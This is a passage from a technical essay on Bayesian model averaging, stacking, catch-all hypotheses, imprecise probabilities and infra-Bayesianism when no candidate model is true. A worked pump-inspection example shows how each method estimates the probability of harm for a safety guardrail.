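This refusal would rule out a lot of science. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, gives the examples of simple equations that relate the air pressure in a tropical storm to its top wind speed, and family trees of languages, which assume that languages split instantly and never mix again. Researchers know that these hypotheses are false and compare them anyway. If they gave each one a probability of zero, no evidence could raise it. Some psychologists have suggested reporting only the odds between models, without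 probabilities. Vassend replies that the meaning of 5 to 1 odds between two false models is no clearer than the meaning of their probabilities.

Perhaps a model's probability is the probability that it is the closest to the truth of the models considered. This interpretation fits the convergence results and doesn't require any model to be true. In *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, Walker (2013) defends using Bayes' rule with a wrong model, partly by identifying which parameter values are then of interest. As Vassend describes the proposal, the prior expresses beliefs about which parameter value minimises the divergence from the truth.

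Vassend objects that Bayes' rule would then combine a prior about one set of hypotheses with a likelihood about another. The likelihood requires a hypothesis such as "the light comes on in 20% of runs", which gives the log a definite probability. The prior would be about claims such as "A is the nearest theory on the list", which doesn't give the log a definite probability because it could be true if the rate were 5% or 33%.

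In the pump example, the difference can be large. Suppose the inspector thinks the runs are independent and considers every warning rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A is nearer than B if the rate is below 33.9%. The probability that A is nearer is therefore 34% before he opens the log, and it rises to about 78% afterwards, which multiplies the odds by about 7. Bayes' rule, applied directly to A and B, multiplies the odds on A by 224. The usual posterior therefore greatly exaggerates the evidence that A is nearer.

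Vassend proposes keeping the hypotheses as they are and changing what probability means. A model's probability is then how strongly the analyst expects it to be closest to the truth, by a measure that suits the analyst's purpose. Someone designing a building to withstand storms wants a line whose largest error in wind speed is small, and can rule out some very steep lines in advance. Someone who only needs a line that crosses the true curve somewhere should prefer steep ones. The two can therefore rightly choose opposite priors even if they have the same background knowledge.

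This fits the pump well, since A is closer to C on the light and B is closer on the harm. But the log favours A by the same factor whatever the inspector's purpose. If he cares about harm, Bayes' rule will move probability away from B, the theory more useful to him. So the proposal makes sense of the prior but puts the posterior in doubt. Vassend accepts that the new meaning may justify some other way of updating, because the standard arguments for Bayes' rule depend on the ordinary meaning of probability.

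### Belief under a supposition

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, keeps Bayes' rule by making every probability hypothetical. The probability of A is the degree of belief the inspector would have in A if he supposed that one of the listed theories was true. He can suppose this while knowing it is false, just as people can discuss what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way. Under this supposition the problem is M-closed, so the ordinary rules apply.

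Vassend complains that Sprenger gives no guidance on how to evaluate such beliefs, and suggests considering the possible world most like ours in which one of the models is true. Vassend argues that this reading makes Sprenger's proposal equivalent to judging which model is closest to the truth. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, basically agrees but thinks the technical details need correction. Sprenger is content to leave the choice of prior open, since subjective Bayesians disagree about priors anyway.

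A more serious difficulty arises when somebody has to act. Supposing that A or B is true, the probability of harm is 0.011. The inspector rejects that supposition, so he still needs a probability of harm for the actual pump. Sprenger compares this to calculating a cannonball's path from an idealised model and then using experience and judgment to correct for air resistance. He acknowledges that the general question of how to get from the model to the real system is unanswered. A gunner can learn the correction by watching where the cannonballs land, but nobody has observed how the new action affects the pump.

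### Weights without belief

Other statisticians justify the posterior without reading it as a degree of belief that a model is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, describe it as the solution to an optimisation problem. The analyst chooses weights q for the models so as to minimise

Σₖ q(Mₖ) × [−log p(D | Mₖ)] + KL(q‖prior)

The sum penalises models that forecast the data badly, and the KL term penalises moving far from the prior. For the pump's log, equal weights on A and B give a total of 66.609, and putting all the weight on A gives 64.596. The minimum is 64.592, at a weight of 224/225 on A, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule. The calculation does not assume that either theory is true.

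Bissiri and Walker's earlier paper, *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2012), argues for the KL term. Jewson explains that with this term, an analyst reaches the same weights whether they use all the data at once or part of it first and the rest later.

The objection is that an optimum is only as meaningful as the quantity it optimises. If the inspector doubled the data term, the odds would be about 50,000 to 1, and if he halved it they would be 15 to 1. All three versions favour A, but with very different degrees of confidence. A model's probabilities fix the scale of the data term when the model is true, but not in any obvious way when it is false. Jewson warns that this kind of optimisation does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful.

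The choice of log score matters too. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) point out in *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* that KL divergence gives a lot of weight to rare outcomes in the tails of a distribution. A single outlier can make a model that forecasts ordinary runs very well score below one that forecasts them less well. This sensitivity may be an advantage for someone worried about disasters, but only for the kinds of event that appear in the data.

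Gelman and Shalizi also don't treat the posterior as belief when every model is false. They use it as a tool within a model, then test the model against the data and replace it if it fails. The pump example is a good argument for their approach. If 300 of 1,000 runs have warnings, the odds on A against B are 3 × 10²³ to 1, so the posterior makes A look almost certain. But the count is 7.9 standard deviations above what A predicts, so a simple check on the same log shows that A is false. More data help here through the check rather than through Bayes' rule.

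After rejecting A, however, the inspector still does not know how likely harm is. The figure of 0.01 depended on A, and he has no other theory to replace it.

Many economists assign priors to the models anyway. Steel considers M-open the more realistic setting for economics and acknowledges that giving probabilities to models known to be false seems contradictory. He therefore reads the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the data-generating process, without being equal to it.

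That is a sensible attitude, but it does not explain why the numbers should add up to 1, since A and B could both be useful proxies, or neither could. Usefulness also depends on the purpose, and the weights can matter a great deal. Steel describes a study of capital punishment by Durlauf and colleagues that compared 20 models of the murder rate. The estimates ran from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved, so someone free to choose the weights could reach almost any conclusion. An economist forecasting growth or inflation can wait for the figures and see which models were useful. An estimate of a policy's effect cannot be checked this way, because nobody observes how many murders there would have been without the policy.

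## Predicting well without a true model

The inspector believes neither A nor B, yet Bayes' rule has put nearly all the posterior weight on A. Suppose he gives up on finding the true theory and just wants the best forecast of the light he can build from A and B. That is a realistic aim in the M-open case, and part of it is guaranteed without any assumptions about the pump.

### Scoring a model on data it has not seen

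His target is the expected log predictive density, or elpd. This is the average log score that a model's forecast would earn on a new observation ỹ:

elpd(M) = ∫ log p(ỹ | D, M) p*(ỹ) dỹ

Here p* is the distribution of new observations. The engineer would use her simulation for p*. The inspector has no such model, so he reuses the log as a sample of the future. Like the ten-fold version, leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) scores a model only on data it was not fitted to, but it holds out a single observation at a time:

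elpd_loo(M) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M)

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except yᵢ.

A and B have no parameters to fit, so their LOO scores are their average scores on the logged runs, −0.639 and −0.693 per run. Leaving runs out matters for a model that learns from them. For example, a model with an unknown warning rate and a uniform prior scores −0.611 per run when it is fitted to all 100 runs and scored on the same runs. When each run is left out in turn, the model assigns a probability of 30/101 to a left-out warning and 70/101 to a left-out quiet run, and its score drops to −0.621.

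Exact leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) fits each model n times, leaving out a different observation each time. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight the sampled parameter values. To leave out yᵢ, they divide each value's weight by the probability that value gives to yᵢ, which cancels the observation's influence. Because a few weights can be very large, they smooth the largest 20% and refit the model without yᵢ when the smoothing looks unreliable for that observation.

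### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights of an average by how well the average itself forecasts held-out data. It started in machine learning in the 1990s as a way to combine point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. With the log score, the weights solve

maximise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

For the pump, a weight of w on A gives a predicted warning rate of 0.5 − 0.3w. The score is highest when this equals the observed rate of 30%, so stacking puts 2/3 of the weight on A and 1/3 on B.

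| Forecast | Weight on A | Warning rate | Average log score on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 20% | −0.639 |
| B alone | 0 | 50% | −0.693 |
| BMA | 0.996 | 20.1% | −0.638 |
| Stacking | 0.667 | 30% | −0.611 |

Both methods average the same two theories, and the difference lies in where the weights go. BMA starts from the probability

Σₖ p(Mₖ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | Mₖ)

in which a single theory accounts for the entire log. A theory that falls slightly behind on each run ends up with almost nothing. For models without free parameters, stacking maximises

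Πᵢ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | Mₖ)

in which different theories can account for different runs. As the log grows, BMA's weight on A goes to 1, while the stacking weight stays near 2/3.

According to Yao, if the models' forecasts differ sharply from case to case, a model's stacking weight is approximately the share of cases in which it forecasts best. The approximation is already close for A and B, which are not very sharply separated. A does better on the 70 quiet runs and B on the 30 warnings. A model that is poor overall can therefore get a useful weight by forecasting best in a few cases, and the model with the largest weight need not be the best one to use alone.

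Stacking cannot predict a probability outside the range of the listed models' predictions. If the light came on in only 10% of runs, no weighted average of 20% and 50% would predict better than 20%, so stacking would give A all the weight, as BMA eventually does.

The two methods also agree under the M-closed assumption. Yao points out that if the analyst uses the BMA forecast as the distribution of future data, the BMA weights have the best expected log score. So the choice between the methods depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about future data.

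### Eight wrong models and fifteen regressions

In their first simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. The candidate with mean 3 is closest to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.08, against 0.18 for the one with mean 4. As the sample grows, BMA therefore ends up forecasting with the mean-3 candidate alone. Stacking keeps a combination, and a mixture with weights of roughly 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 would have a divergence of only about 0.01. Over 500 repetitions, with samples of up to 200, stacking had a better log score than BMA except in the very smallest samples. It still could not recover the true distribution, because mixing candidates with different means gives a variance above 1.

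They also added copies of the candidate centred on 4 to the list, keeping the sample size at 15. The first copy doubles that candidate's prior weight under BMA, and BMA's forecasts got worse as more copies were added. Stacking's forecasts did not change, apart from numerical noise. This is an advantage when a list contains many near-duplicates, as a computer-generated list might. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for candidate models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect that any of them is true.

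In the same simulation, the older form of stacking, which scores only the mean forecast and not the whole distribution, got the mean right. But its predictive distribution was broad and oddly shaped, because many different sets of weights give the same mean and therefore the same score.

The regression study used an outcome that depended weakly on 15 variables. It fitted models to samples of 5 to 200 observations and tested them on 200 others, with 100 repetitions. In the M-open version, each of the 15 candidate models used only one variable. Stacking of predictive distributions outperformed the six alternatives at nearly every sample size. BMA predicted better than selecting one model, but its advantage shrank as its weight concentrated on a single candidate.

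In the M-closed version, the first candidate used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to the last, which used all 15 and was therefore correct. With large samples, most methods found the correct model, but BMA did not, and it forecast much worse than stacking. This seems surprising, since BMA is suited to the M-closed setting. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the priors on the coefficients. BMA predicts best on average when the coefficients are drawn from its priors, and these were not. With more data, BMA should eventually find the full model too, since every smaller model falls behind by a fixed amount per observation, but 200 observations were not enough.

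Yao and colleagues found that the LOO approximation was poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, which makes the stacking weights unstable.

### Why cross-validation can stand in for a belief model

Stacking does not weight models by Bayes' rule, but Le and Clarke justified it in Bayesian terms by treating the choice of weights as a decision. The best weights maximise the expected score of the combined forecast under the analyst's distribution for the next observation. They proved that, under mild conditions and for any fixed weights, the difference between this expected score and the leave-one-out score goes to zero as the sample grows. Stacking therefore approximates the choice a Bayesian would make, without the analyst having to write down a distribution for the next observation.

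The expectation in that proof uses the analyst's own predictive distribution. Zulj and colleagues wanted a result about the process that actually generates the data. They proved an "oracle property" for stacking the average forecasts of Bayesian linear regressions:

L(ŵ) / min over w of L(w) → 1

Here L(w) is the loss from using weights w, and ŵ are the weights that cross-validation selects. In large samples, the selected weights do as well as the best weights one could choose knowing the process fully, and so at least as well as any single candidate model.

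The theorem therefore belongs to the M-complete case, and so do simulations, because someone has to write the program that generates the data. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) tested stacking on forecasts over space and time, first with the true model among the candidates and then without it, and got broadly comparable results. It calls the second case M-open but acknowledges that "M-complete" would also fit. Simulations cannot test the strict version of M-open, in which nobody can conceive of a true process.

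### Should the method recognise a true simple model?

Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objected in 2018 that cross-validation does not strongly favour a simple model over a more complicated one, even in the elementary case where unlimited data agree perfectly with the simple model.

One of their examples also applies to a warning light. Under the simple theory, the warning rate is exactly 50%. Under the flexible one, the rate is unknown, with a uniform prior, for example. If warnings arrive in exactly half of n runs, the simple theory's total LOO score is higher by n log((n + 1)/n), which never exceeds 1. If we exponentiate the total scores to get weights, the simple theory's weight approaches 73% as n grows. The Bayes factor in its favour, however, keeps growing, to about 80 after 10,000 runs and 800 after a million.

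Aki Vehtari replied in a blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, and then with colleagues in print. He accepts that cross-validation will not reliably identify a true model. But the test assumes that one of the models is true, and he recommends cross-validation when none is. An analyst who believes the M-closed assumption can use the BMA forecast as a reference model.

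He also questions whether the failure matters. After a million runs, the flexible theory also forecasts 50%, so the two theories make nearly the same predictions. Vehtari was surprised that the simple theory got so much weight and would have expected a weight nearer one half. In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) add that they do not recommend the kind of weight Gronau and Wagenmakers used. Stacking would give the simple theory all the weight in this example, though they do not claim that stacking finds the true model in general.

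If the true rate differs from 50% by a small amount ε, a posterior for the rate becomes precise enough to reveal the difference after roughly 1/ε² runs. Cross-validation needs far more runs, because it makes no assumptions about future data and has to estimate their distribution from the sample. Vehtari calls this "the price we pay for not trusting any model".

The reply is convincing for forecasting. Its weak point is the advice that when two models give similar predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the analyst uses. This holds only for the quantities on which their predictions agree. A and A′ give identical forecasts of the warning light, but the probability of harm is 0.01 under A and 0.9 under A′.

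### Several settings of one model

The same problem arises within a single model with a free parameter. The posterior may have several separate peaks, called modes. Analysts usually explore a posterior with a sampler, a program that moves through the parameter values and visits the probable ones more often. A sampler that starts near one mode may never reach the others. In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) suggest running many samplers from scattered starting points and stacking the results as if each run were a separate model.

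They meant stacking as a repair for a computing problem, but the stacked forecast can be better than the one a perfect sampler would give. In their example, half the data scatter around 10 and half around −10, each half following a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails. The model has only one centre. With 100 observations, the exact posterior put nearly all its probability on the right-hand mode and so described only half the data. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52. From their formulas, the expected log score in large samples is about −4.8 per observation for the exact posterior and −3.1 for the stacked forecast, nearly the same as for the true process.

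This can happen only because the model is wrong. If the data had come from a single centre, a posterior concentrated on one centre would have been correct. The repair also works only if the sampler has found each useful mode. In one example, a single normal distribution was fitted to data clustered around 5 and −5. The posterior had just one mode, near 5/3, where there were hardly any data, so stacking had no other modes to combine.

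McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, avoid the dependence on modes by changing the definition of the posterior. In Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's formulation, the ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimises

−Σᵢ ∫ log p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

The predictively oriented posterior moves the average inside the logarithm:

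−Σᵢ log ∫ p(xᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

The first expression averages the scores of the individual settings, and it moves towards the best single setting as the sample grows. The second scores the averaged forecast, as stacking does, but also includes a prior. On the pump's log with equal priors, the second gives A a weight of 0.65, slightly below stacking's 0.67 because the prior pulls the weight towards one half.

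How much this helps depends on how the model is wrong, and McLatchie and colleagues distinguish three cases. Sometimes no average forecasts better than the best single setting, as when the light comes on in 10% of runs. Sometimes an average forecasts better but still doesn't match the true process. Sometimes an average reproduces the true process exactly, which they call convex recovery. Theory C's 30% warning rate is an example, because it lies between A's rate and B's.

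They prove, under regularity conditions, that in large samples the new posterior forecasts better than the ordinary one in the second case and converges to the true distribution in the third. If the model is correct, the two posteriors forecast almost equally well. With convex recovery and the log score, the forecast's 95% intervals also contain new observations about 95% of the time in large samples, which is generally not true without convex recovery.

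The new posterior stays spread out when no single setting is adequate, no matter how much data arrive. McLatchie and colleagues compare this to the Hubble tension in cosmology, where the standard cosmological model predicts a different expansion rate for the universe than some measurements give. More measurements of the same kind would not make anyone more confident in the model.

The drawback is that the analyst has to rerun the whole optimisation when a new observation arrives, instead of updating the existing posterior. Sampling is also harder, because the posterior has no explicit formula. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation that standard samplers can handle. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the method to Gaussian processes, a standard family of flexible curves.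 White and colleagues tried the approach on a physical model of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, and reported better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than with standard inference.

### A guarantee for any log whatever

All these results hold in the limit of large samples, and most assume that the data come from some distribution. Ordinary Bayesian averaging has a guarantee that requires neither condition. On any sequence of data, the Bayesian mixture's total log loss (the negative of its total log score) exceeds that of any listed model j by at most log(1/P(j)), where P(j) is the model's prior probability.

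The proof takes two lines. Let m(D) be the probability the mixture gives to the data D. Then

m(D) = Σₖ P(k) Pₖ(D) ≥ P(j) Pⱼ(D)

−log m(D) ≤ −log Pⱼ(D) + log(1/P(j))

The first line comes from dropping every term of the sum except model j's, and the second from taking logarithms. The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, because m(D) is the product of the mixture's forecasts for each run, each updated on all earlier runs.

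With equal priors on A and B, the excess is at most log 2, or 0.693. On the monitor's log, A's total loss is 63.90 and the mixture's is 64.59, a difference of 0.689. The bound would still be 0.693 after a million runs, or if someone chose every warning to maximize the forecaster's loss. It also applies to predicting the works of Shakespeare letter by letter, Clarke and colleagues' example of data with no true model, provided each listed model assigns a probability to every next letter.

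However, the comparison is with the best model on the list, which may be poor. If 30% of runs have warnings, the mixture of A and B stays close to A and loses about 29 more than a steady 30% forecast over 1,000 runs. A longer list can fix this with little added loss. Suppose the inspector lists 101 fixed blends of A and B, from all A to all B in steps of 1%, with equal priors. His total loss then exceeds that of the best blend by at most log 101, or about 4.6, whatever the outcomes of the runs. One of the blends gives each run a 29.9% chance of a warning, so over the same 1,000 runs he loses at most about 4.6 more than the steady 30% forecast, instead of 29 more.

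### Nobody scored the harm

The inspector now has a very good forecast of the light. If he applies the stacking weights to the new action, he gets

(2/3) × 0.01 + (1/3) × 0.3 = 0.107

while the true probability of harm under C is 0.6. The figure is less bad than the 0.011 from BMA, and it even falls on the right side of the engineer's threshold of 0.02. But that is luck. Had B put the probability of harm at 0.03 instead of 0.3, the weights would be exactly the same, the stacked estimate would be 0.017, and he would allow the action.

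Stacking also hides the problem. A's forecast of 20% was visibly too low for a log with 30 warnings, but the stacked forecast matches the warning rate exactly, so checking that rate will reveal nothing wrong. The 101 blends have the same defect. Their guarantee limits the loss on forecasts of the light, and it would stay the same if the inspector changed every harm figure on the list.

These methods help predict harm only if the monitor observes whether harm occurred and includes it in the score. Future cases must also resemble past ones. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues say that cross-validation fails at all its tasks when the data do not represent the future, and they warn particularly about rare events. An action nobody has tried is an extreme example. The log-loss guarantee still holds in such cases, but it ensures only that the mixture will do little worse than the best listed model,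 and every listed model may be wrong about the new cases.

Rare harm is a problem even when the monitor records it. Suppose the action has gone ahead once, harmlessly, and that A gave this outcome a probability of 0.99 while B gave it 0.7. Stacking puts all the weight on A because A predicted every observation better, and it would still do so after ten or a thousand harmless trials. BMA favors A less strongly, with odds of 1.4 to 1 after one trial and 32 to 1 after ten. Vehtari makes the same point about a rare disease. If a survey found hundreds of healthy people and nobody who was ill, he would insist on stronger prior information rather than assume that future data will resemble the survey.

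The scores become informative when harm is frequent. If the monitor could try the action on 50 spare pumps and 30 of them failed, stacking on those outcomes would put all the weight on B, because no weighted average of 0.01 and 0.3 is closer to 0.6 than 0.3 itself. The estimate would still be only half the true figure. But B predicts about 15 failures, and 30 is 4.6 standard deviations above that. The inspector would therefore have good reason to think that the right theory is missing from his list.

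## Leaving room for hypotheses that are not on the list

The inspector would rather allow for a missing theory before 30 spare pumps have failed. He could add a hypothesis that stands for everything he has not thought of. He could also work with ranges of probability and prepare for the worst, or keep his list and watch for signs that it has failed.

### "Something else"

The inspector can add "none of these" to his list and give it part of the prior probability. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all. Since the truth must be either a listed theory or something else, the probabilities can now properly add up to 1.

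In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard doubted that adding a catch-all hypothesis works. He argued that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that "something else" always completes the list, and that its probability is usually very small. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows that probability, and we can't apply Bayes' rule to the catch-all without it. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities are "particularly vague".

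In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon explains why it is hard to estimate the probability of the data under the catch-all, which includes every theory that nobody has thought of yet. Some of those theories, combined with what people already know, would imply the observed data with certainty, while others would make the data very unlikely. To average over them, an analyst would have to guess the future history of science. Salmon therefore recommends comparing only the listed theories with one another, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratios of their probabilities.

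That is enough for choosing between A and B, since the odds stay at 224 to 1 whatever the catch-all contains. To estimate harm, the inspector also needs the probability of the catch-all and the probability of harm if the catch-all is true, and "none of these" provides neither.

### The catch-all in the pump example

Suppose the inspector gives A and B a prior of 0.475 each and the catch-all 0.05. To apply Bayes' rule he must make the catch-all more definite, so he treats it as an unknown warning rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and the runs independent. The probability of his particular log is then

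∫ θ³⁰ (1 − θ)⁷⁰ dθ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸

with θ running from 0 to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the log | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.8297 |
| B | 0.475 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0037 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.1666 |

The catch-all has risen from 5% to about 17%, because 30 warnings fit neither A nor B well. If h is the probability of harm when the catch-all is true, the averaged probability of harm is

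0.0094 + 0.1666h

which lies anywhere from 0.009 to 0.18. The log has no bearing on h. With the engineer's threshold of 0.02, the inspector should allow the action if h is below about 6.4% and block it otherwise, so the decision depends on a number for which he has no evidence.

The 17% also depends partly on choices he made. If he had spread the same 5% over warning rates between 25% and 35%, the catch-all would now have about 59%. If he had kept the uniform spread but started the catch-all at 1%, it would now have under 4%. The catch-all is also much narrower than "none of these", because it assumes an unknown but constant warning rate and so leaves out theories in which warnings come in clusters or become more common as the pump ages.

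More data make the estimate of harm less definite. If 300 of 1,000 runs have warnings, the odds on the catch-all against A are about 6.5 billion to 1, and the averaged probability of harm is effectively h, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Without the catch-all, the estimate from the same log was 0.010, with high confidence. Adding the catch-all removes that false certainty but does not provide a new estimate.

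A catch-all is harder to handle in a guardrail that uses the worst credible theory. For the catch-all to count as a possible true theory at δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so a catch-all with 17% probability is certainly in the credible set. If the designer sets h to 1, the bound is 1 for every action and the guardrail blocks everything. With a lower h, the bound may depend only on the value the designer chose.

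If warnings kept arriving in exactly 20% of runs, the catch-all would leave the set after about 1,800 runs, because A would have forecast the light better. But its removal would rule out only other warning rates, not a theory such as A′, which differs from A only on harm.

### Adding theories later

The catch-all may be more useful as a reserve of probability for theories proposed later. In *Vindication*, the philosopher Abner Shimony defended a "tempering condition", which requires every seriously proposed hypothesis to have a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted. Paul Teller objected that "seriously proposed" is vague, and that only experience can show whether serious proposals tend to be closer to the truth than others. Shimony accepted that experience matters but replied that refusing to favour serious proposals amounts to giving up on people's ability to make good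 guesses.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They report that Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. They also discuss John Earman's picture, in which each new theory is "shaven off" from the catch-all and takes some of its probability. Earman worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares.

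Wenmackers and Romeijn start from the set of all probability distributions over the possible data. The listed theories occupy part of this set, and the catch-all is the rest. They write its prior as τ and its probability for the data as x(D), and give neither a value. If p₀ is the prior that A would have without a catch-all, then

p(A | D) = (1 − τ) p₀(A) P_A(D) / [(1 − τ) Σₖ p₀(k) Pₖ(D) + τ x(D)]

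where the sum runs over the listed theories. Nobody can calculate this number, but the denominator cancels when A is compared with B. When somebody proposes a new theory, the analyst gives it a prior after the fact, calculates how well it would have predicted the old data, and rescales the other theories without changing their ratios. Because τ has no definite value, the catch-all cannot run out in the way that Earman feared.

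Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is careless. The odds are over three million to one that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so unlikely even for a careless kitchen that she considers another explanation, contaminated test strips, which would make five positives certain. With equal priors, the same results favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1.

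The inspector could reinterpret the pump's log in the same way. If somebody proposed C today and he gave all three theories equal priors, the existing log would favour C over A by about 17 to 1. His estimate of harm would rise from 0.011 to 0.57 without any new observation.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this flexibility removes the usual guarantee that beliefs converge to the truth. They may fail to converge if there is an endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to fit the data collected so far. The proposed repair is to assume that a new theory would have predicted the old data exactly as well as the analyst did, so that it gains no advantage from fitting them. If the inspector followed this rule, C would need more than 100 further runs to build up the 17-to-1 lead, and he might allow the action in the meantime.

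Wenmackers and Romeijn also accept that their framework, like Sprenger's, gives only beliefs that are conditional on the truth being on the current list. Barnard had pressed this point against Dennis Lindley, who answered that all probabilities are conditional. Barnard imagined two pennies that each had a one-third probability of being unbiased, with the two probabilities calculated from different lists of alternatives. He saw no reason to act in the same way in both cases. Good, another participant, suggested making a conditional bet. This is not enough for the pump, because a bet is void if its condition turns out to be false, but a broken pump would still be broken.

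### Ranges of probability

The inspector can keep every value of h instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys approaches that replace a single distribution with a less precise description of belief. A common version uses a set of distributions, called a credal set. This set is usually convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* calls this approach "convex Bayesianism", in contrast to the "strict" kind, which uses a single distribution.

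If h can be anything from 0 to 1, the inspector's credal set gives harm a lower probability of 0.009 and an upper probability of 0.18. A cautious rule for acting on such a set K is to choose the action a with the best worst case:

maximise over a: min over P in K of E_P[u(a)]

With the engineer's payoffs, allowing the action has a worst-case expected value of 1 − 50 × 0.176 = −7.8. Blocking it is worth 0, so the inspector blocks it. He did not have to invent a value for h, but the 17% still depends on how he defined the catch-all.

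This caution can block a beneficial action when A is true. Suppose the log had contained 20 warnings, exactly as A predicts. The catch-all would have fallen to about 1%, and the upper probability of harm would be 0.0203, still just above the threshold of 0.02. The inspector would therefore block an action whose true expected value is +0.5.

He could also leave out prior probabilities and use just A, B and their averages over whole logs as his credal set. The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. But A and B each have a fixed harm figure, and both give every log of warnings a positive probability. Both therefore stay in the set however badly B forecasts the light, and the upper probability of harm remains 0.3 after a million runs. To learn from the log, the inspector needs either to weigh the theories against each other or a rule for dropping some.

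### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that learn by acting in an environment that may not match any of their hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to misspecified priors and nonrealizability. An agent that is part of the world it is learning about cannot contain an exact model of that world, so any list of complete descriptions will generally omit its true environment.

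In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of environments. "The new action causes harm with probability at most 0.6, and the light may do anything" is such a hypothesis. The agent can spread prior probability over several of these sets, but within each set it assumes the worst environment.

nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory's basic objects, infradistributions, as a generalization of credal sets. In the original construction, an infradistribution H is a set of pairs (m, b), subject to some further conditions. Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number that is at least 0. The value of a quantity f is

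E_H[f] = min over (m, b) in H of (∫ f dm + b)

For an ordinary credal set, every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0. When data arrive, the agent restricts each m to the outcomes consistent with the data, adds to its b the value the agent would have expected if the data had come out differently, and then rescales the results. This rule keeps the agent from abandoning a plan that was best by its own worst-case standard when it made the plan, which can happen if it updates each distribution separately.

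The guarantee is easiest to state for a single set H of environments. Let U be the agent's total utility and π its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The best worst case is

V(H) = max over π of min over μ in H of E[U | μ, π]

An agent that follows the maximising policy can expect at least V(H) in every environment in H, because V(H) is the minimum over those environments. An agent with many such hypotheses does not know in advance which of them hold. The aim is for it to do nearly as well, in the long run, as V(H) for any H on its list that contains the true environment. To do this, the agent must be able to learn the class of hypotheses. In particular, it must be able to recover from mistakes it makes while learning, which it cannot do if an action causes irreversible harm.

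The approach assumes only that one of the sets contains the truth, which is weaker than assuming that one of the theories is true. C belongs to the set "harm at most 0.6" even if nobody has thought of C. A hypothesis could also be a theory about one seal that leaves the rest of the pump unspecified. Bengio and colleagues' harm bounds do not yet allow such partial theories.

Choosing how large to make the set is difficult. If the action is worth 1 when it goes well, a worst-case agent allows it only if the loss from harm is less than 1 divided by the highest probability of harm in the set.

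| Highest probability of harm in the set | Allows the action if the loss is below | Does the set allow for C? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | no |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | no |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

The inspector cannot determine from the log which row to use. If he chooses 0.3, the guarantee does not apply to a pump that follows C. If he chooses 1, he covers every possibility but allows only actions whose benefit exceeds the harm they could do. Blocking might also cause harm, for example by stopping a pump and flooding a building. If the set is wide enough to include the worst outcomes of both allowing and blocking, and those outcomes are equally bad, the rule ranks neither choice above the other.

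### Testing whether the list has failed

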